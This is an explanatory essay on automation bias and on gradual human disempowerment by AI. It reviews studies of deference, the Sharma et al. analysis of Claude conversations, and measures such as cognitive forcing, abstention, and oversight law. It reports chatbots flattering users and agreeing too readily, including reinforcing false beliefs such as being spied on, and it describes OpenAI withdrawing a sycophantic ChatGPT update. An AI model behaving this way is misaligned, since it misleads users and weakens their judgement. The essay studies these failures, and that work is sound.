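Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions neglect people they do not need. As evidence, they point to states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is a counterexample, because it became rich from oil and stayed a democracy, perhaps because it already had strong institutions. Pensioners are another, because they keep their votes and incomes after they stop working. But both examples depend on most other people still working, which would no longer be true in the society Kulveit and colleagues describe.

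*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this and a similar account, pointing out that such scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Government limits on AI or a long technical standstill would break that sequence. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition makes such limits hard to agree on and harder to keep, which is a political forecast that no experiment can settle.

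The two dangers require different responses. If Dennett is right, institutions should test machines carefully and give them authority only where they perform well. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, the machines would pass those tests, and each success would be a reason to give them more authority. Even perfectly calibrated trust would not help, because the scenario does not depend on anyone overrating them.

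### What people hand over to a chatbot

Sharma and colleagues looked for early signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. A language model rated the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read them. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and others worked for Anthropic.

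The researchers looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. They rated each risk from none to severe. The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe risks to users' judgements and actions were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of false beliefs.

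Moderate risks were more common, and risk varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, as did about 5% of those about health. The figure was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send its messages word for word. Others called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions. A few regretted what they had done, and the researchers recorded the phrase "it wasn't me".

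These rates do not measure deference to the machine, however. The risk of false beliefs usually arose because Claude deferred to users, agreeing too readily with what they already thought, for example that someone was spying on them. The researchers also point out that deferring is often harmless, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, as distinct from risk. They found signs that users had adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They found no clear case of a distorted moral judgement. The true rates are probably higher, since few people return to tell a chatbot that its advice went badly. But the model that rated the conversations could make mistakes. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels.

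Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. A company that trains its chatbot to please users may therefore make such conversations more common. Their share of rated conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, although this may be because different people were leaving ratings.

### Ministers, legislators and voters

Politicians use chatbots too. Sharma and colleagues mention that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use them to write speeches. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked AI tools for a second opinion. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on, according to records released the same year under freedom of information law.

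Politicians who consult AI may still be using their own judgement. A minister can ask for a second opinion and reject it, and a legislator who gets help with a speech may already know what she wants to say. But a parliament exists partly so that somebody will raise objections to a bill, and if many legislators ask the same few models about it, they may all overlook the same objection.

The same applies to voters. When people misunderstand a policy for separate reasons, some of their errors cancel out in the vote count. A chatbot that misdescribes the policy to everyone pushes them all in one direction, even if it isn't meant to persuade anyone, and a small shift can decide an election. The harm depends on how many people ask, whether they ask the same model, and what they would otherwise have read.

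### Distrust, competition and poor human judgement

Public distrust of AI might keep institutions from relying on it too much, but it has protected individuals only weakly. The investors who preferred human advisers moved just as far towards an AI's advice. Postmasters distrusted Horizon from the beginning, but the Post Office controlled the system and the evidence about it. Their distrust had an effect only after they organised and took the Post Office to court, about twenty years after the rollout.

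Competition between AI companies also offers some protection. It gives an institution another system to compare with its own, and in the hiring simulation it greatly reduced the number of people whom every firm rejected. But it can't help much if rival systems make the same mistakes, or if an institution depends too heavily on one supplier to switch.

The strongest argument for institutional deference is that human judgement is often poor. If each of the nine board members were right 60% of the time, a majority vote would be right about 73% of the time, so they would do much better to follow a machine that was right 90% of the time. People's errors are also rarely independent. Doctors who learned from the same textbook may all miss the same disease, and officials may share a prejudice.

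A fault in a shared program is easier to correct than a prejudice shared by thousands of officials, because engineers can fix the program everywhere at once, while each official would have to change their mind. But somebody has to look for the fault and be willing to admit it. Fujitsu's employees had found faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, before the first branch used it.

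## What reduces unwarranted deference

Making people warier of a machine will probably stop them following some of its wrong advice, but it may also stop them following some of its right advice. Suppose people follow a program 90% of the time when it is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. If a warning lowers those figures to 70% and 60%, people are relying on the program less whether it is right or wrong. If the warning leaves the first figure unchanged and lowers the second to 50%, people have become better at telling right advice from wrong. Payment and immediate feedback improved this ability in Shaw and Nave's experiments, but few real decisions come with such quick feedback.

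### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people as they make a decision so that they have to think for themselves. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it with advice from a simulated AI. The 199 online participants saw pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The AI named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of cases.

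Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button. These three forcing designs worked about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer committing to an answer over a delay. The table combines the three designs and covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| Result | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
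|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped people resist the AI's wrong suggestions, though they still did much worse on those questions than people without an AI. It hardly changed overall accuracy, because people with forcing also used the AI's correct suggestions less. Judging from the averages, accuracy on questions where the AI was right fell from about 72% to about 67%.

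So forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 where the AI was right. People got somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but right suggestions were three times as common, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. If people behaved the same way with other AIs, forcing would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by almost 4 points. A hospital might still accept that loss if following wrong advice did far more harm than rejecting right advice.

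Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and the more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do with it when the AI was wrong. A company that chose a design based on users' preferences might therefore leave them more exposed to the AI's errors.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations in decisions about whether psychiatric patients might become violent. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind a plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. None of these groups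 accepted flawed drafts significantly less often than people who did neither. The group that looked for assumptions had the best raw scores, but did worse than the group without forcing after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks.

The order in which doctors and an AI give their opinions may matter less than the theory behind forcing suggests. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. The doctors and the AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone in either case. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments also committed to an answer before talking to the adviser, and many still gave up correct answers they were sure of.

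Forcing adds work before a person can accept advice. Many jobs instead add work for anyone who rejects it. A clerk, for example, might approve a program's figure with one click but have to fill in a form to change it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 Americans check emissions figures that had supposedly come from an AI reading company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures than those who did not. An employer could avoid this by letting one person flag errors and another correct them.

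Beck and colleagues had surveyed the same people about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Sceptics found errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, so they were not simply rejecting everything. Because the survey came first, doing the task could not have influenced people's answers, as it might have in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Sceptics may still have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they work.

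Warnings are meant to create this kind of scepticism. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told people in a medical setting how often an AI's recommendations were wrong, presenting the same figure to some as its accuracy and to others as its risk of error. Emphasising the risk of error protected people more against the AI's bias. But a general warning doesn't identify which recommendations are wrong, so it can help people distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones only if it prompts them to check.

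### Explanations that make checking easier

People often treat a machine's explanation as a sign of competence and don't examine it, even though it should help them notice bad reasoning. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that many explanations fail because checking them takes about as much work as doing the task alone. For instance, to check an AI's estimate of the calories in a meal, you might have to estimate the calories in every ingredient. Sánchez suggested a similar reason why doctors do better with marks on an image than with a written diagnosis.

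Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea by having people find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants it also drew its route through the maze. When its answer was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced the route could see the mistake.

In small and medium-sized mazes, the drawn route did not detectably change how often people accepted wrong answers. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where solving the puzzle alone was hard but following a line was still fairly easy. Overall accuracy also rose there, so people were not simply rejecting the AI more often. Writing the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") removed the benefit.

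In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, and the colour effectively revealed that the AI had failed. Still, the result suggests that people seldom follow a machine when they can see that it is wrong.

Explanations were unusually likely to help with the mazes, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A chatbot's wrong answers often have no visible mistake. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

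Designers have also tried giving only part of an explanation, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. In these tasks at least, people were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and least likely with a full explanation, which made the answer easier to check.

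### Showing the evidence

People can also check a machine's answer against the documents it came from. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including one about whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. Participants could read two documents about each claim on the same screen, then either use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

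Participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. That gap is much wider than in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, where people followed 93% of the correct answers they looked up and 80% of the wrong ones. But the tasks were very different, and everyone in Warren and colleagues' experiment could see the evidence, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the documents. Participants also declined to use about a quarter of the correct verdicts. If they did more research in each of those cases, they spent extra time but did not necessarily make a wrong decision.

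People seem more likely to check sources when checking is convenient. About two-thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% followed links to outside sources. Written explanations made people less likely to open all the documents. Among participants who got no explanation, 83% did so, compared with 55% to 57% of those who got one. The type of explanation did not change how often people used right or wrong verdicts.

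Showing people evidence can also mislead them. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. Evidence can also help only the people who look at it, as with Liao and Sundar's verification button.

### Saying how sure the machine is

If a machine reports how likely each answer is to be wrong, people can focus on checking the doubtful ones. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in the first person, with phrases like "I'm not sure, but". However, such phrases help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the machine expresses more doubt about the wrong ones.

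Displaying an AI's certainty can mislead people when it is unrelated to accuracy. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the AI showed its certainty as a percentage, but the researchers had chosen the claims so that high and low percentages were equally common among right and wrong verdicts. People still used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. Relying on the percentage led them to reject some right verdicts and accept some wrong ones.

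*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three ways of changing a language model's advice. The 400 participants answered questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many objects were in a photograph. Some saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information, some saw the model's less certain words highlighted in red, and others saw an argument that did not state the answer.

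On the law school questions, only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of how often people followed right advice to how often they followed wrong advice, but it did not significantly improve their final scores. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. It would have reached 62% if people had always chosen the right answer when either they or the model had it. In the estimation task, the disclaimer and the unfinished argument both reduced the weight people gave to advice, but neither made their estimates significantly more accurate.

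Each person answered only four questions, and the researchers suspect that people who saw the same disclaimer every day would learn to ignore it. Among Skitka's students, those who saw the word "Verify" beside every prompt followed as many wrong prompts as those who didn't see it.

### Machines that decline to answer

A machine can also withhold its answer when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention. This keeps people from following the wrong answers it withholds, but they also lose any correct answers it withholds by mistake.

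Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested abstention with 259 American clinicians who treated simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI scored each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which could occur in any combination. For some clinicians, it replaced its wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you". It also withheld a few correct scores, since no real system would detect its errors perfectly.

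On the conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time, compared with 50% for clinicians who saw the wrong scores. Showing a message that the AI was abstaining, instead of the wrong score, recovered part of that loss. But clinicians who saw the message failed to treat conditions that needed treatment significantly more often than clinicians working alone, and in respiratory failure a missed treatment can be more harmful than an unnecessary one. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it was not.

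Abstention might also change how people respond to the advice a machine does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision. For the other, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle decisions, after the researchers had explained that it would advise only when its input was likely to help. Both groups then received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions.

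| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as financial experts | 38% accepted | 53% accepted |
| Everyone else | 73% accepted | 68% accepted |

The increase among self-rated experts is unlikely to be due to chance, but the small fall among the others may be. The researchers think abstaining spared the experts the tiring work of comparing every recommendation with their own view. Experts who had advice every time became less willing to accept it as the experiment went on. But the researchers estimate that this relief accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. Abstaining did not seem to work by making the remaining advice look more credible, since it did not raise the experts' confidence in the recommendations any more than other people's.

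All the advice in this experiment was correct, so accepting more of it could only help. If some had been wrong, the experts might have accepted more of that too. The AI also abstained at random, so an abstention didn't indicate that a question was hard. The experiment therefore shows that abstention can reduce under-reliance among people who think highly of themselves, but not that it helps them tell right advice from wrong.

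### Less humanlike chatbots

Making a chatbot less like a person probably lowers reliance on its good advice as well as its bad advice. Liao and Sundar found that a less conversational style lowered trust, but they tested it only on false information. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people gave up correct answers less often after a bare hint than after a conversation. But a bare hint leaves out the reasons, which a user might need to recognise good advice.

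Removing signs of feeling from a chatbot may reduce deference even less. Colombatto and colleagues found that people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious were no more likely to take its advice on factual questions. A colder chatbot might still protect people from emotional dependence.

Some laws require a chatbot's operator to tell users that it isn't human. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The European Union's AI Act also requires disclosure for systems that talk to people. These rules can correct the belief that a chatbot is human, but not an inflated opinion of a chatbot that users already know is a machine.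 In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, such a notice did not reduce persuasion, whereas disclosing the chatbot's instructions halved it.

### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec states that the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them". Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, the model should avoid flattery and should not encourage people to rely on it when this is not in their genuine interest. The constitution allows reliance that people would endorse on reflection, such as when someone wants working code but doesn't want to learn programming. Its guidance also includes "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude".

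Publishing a rule against flattery doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In April 2025, two months after publishing such a rule, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much. Companies also have a commercial reason to let their models please people, and in Sharma and colleagues' data, people gave the riskier conversations above-average approval.

So far, there is little evidence that reducing flattery reduces deference. The newer model in Jones and colleagues' experiments flattered people much less often than the older one but was still very persuasive. A chatbot that stops flattering people may even give them more opportunities to defer to it. If ChatGPT had disagreed more with the donors in Maier and colleagues' lottery experiment, it might have been more useful to those who could judge its reasons, but it might also have had more influence over the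 rest.

### Human oversight as a legal duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit, policing and medicine. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output.

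These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

Teaching people about automation bias helps modestly. Skitka's students who learned about it followed fewer wrong prompts but missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce. Article 14 of the EU AI Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, generally requiring two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka's pairs did no better than students working alone, but they worked together. Two people who check separately may catch more, provided the second doesn't relax because the first has already looked.

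Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that oversight duties like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they assumed people could reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests they can't. Such duties can therefore make a faulty or controversial system look legitimate without correcting it. An agency can adopt the system and answer its critics by pointing to the official who reviews each decision. If the system does harm, the agency and the supplier can blame that official.

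Green would require institutions to show that using an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and to present evidence that their form of human oversight works, before they adopt one. The public could then review the case, and the institution could not go ahead without democratic approval.

One reply is that imperfect oversight may still be better than none. Skitka's students caught about a third of the wrong prompts, and an unsupervised machine would have caught none. This is fair if the agency would have used the system anyway, but Green worries that the agency might not have been allowed to use it without the promise of oversight. The reply is also weaker for very accurate systems, because a reviewer who overrules the machine when it is right can make the results worse.

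Oversight may have purposes besides catching errors. For example, a judge can explain a sentence or be lenient for reasons that a risk score leaves out. Someone who values oversight for these reasons could accept that judges are poor at spotting a score's mistakes and still want them to decide. But the judge would need enough time and authority to depart from the score, which a formal right to overrule it does not ensure.

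Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts that human overseers are often unreliable, but would keep them and design institutions around that weakness. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he observes that the AI Act gives little guidance on how to make oversight effective. He recommends having others check overseers, somewhat as democracies do with officials, because overseers can't be assumed to be competent and well-motivated.

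Green's and Laux's proposals both depend on knowing how well a particular group of reviewers performs. An agency could measure this by slipping cases with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work, including some where the system's recommendation was wrong. It would need to count both the wrong recommendations they caught and the right ones they rejected, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every wrong one.
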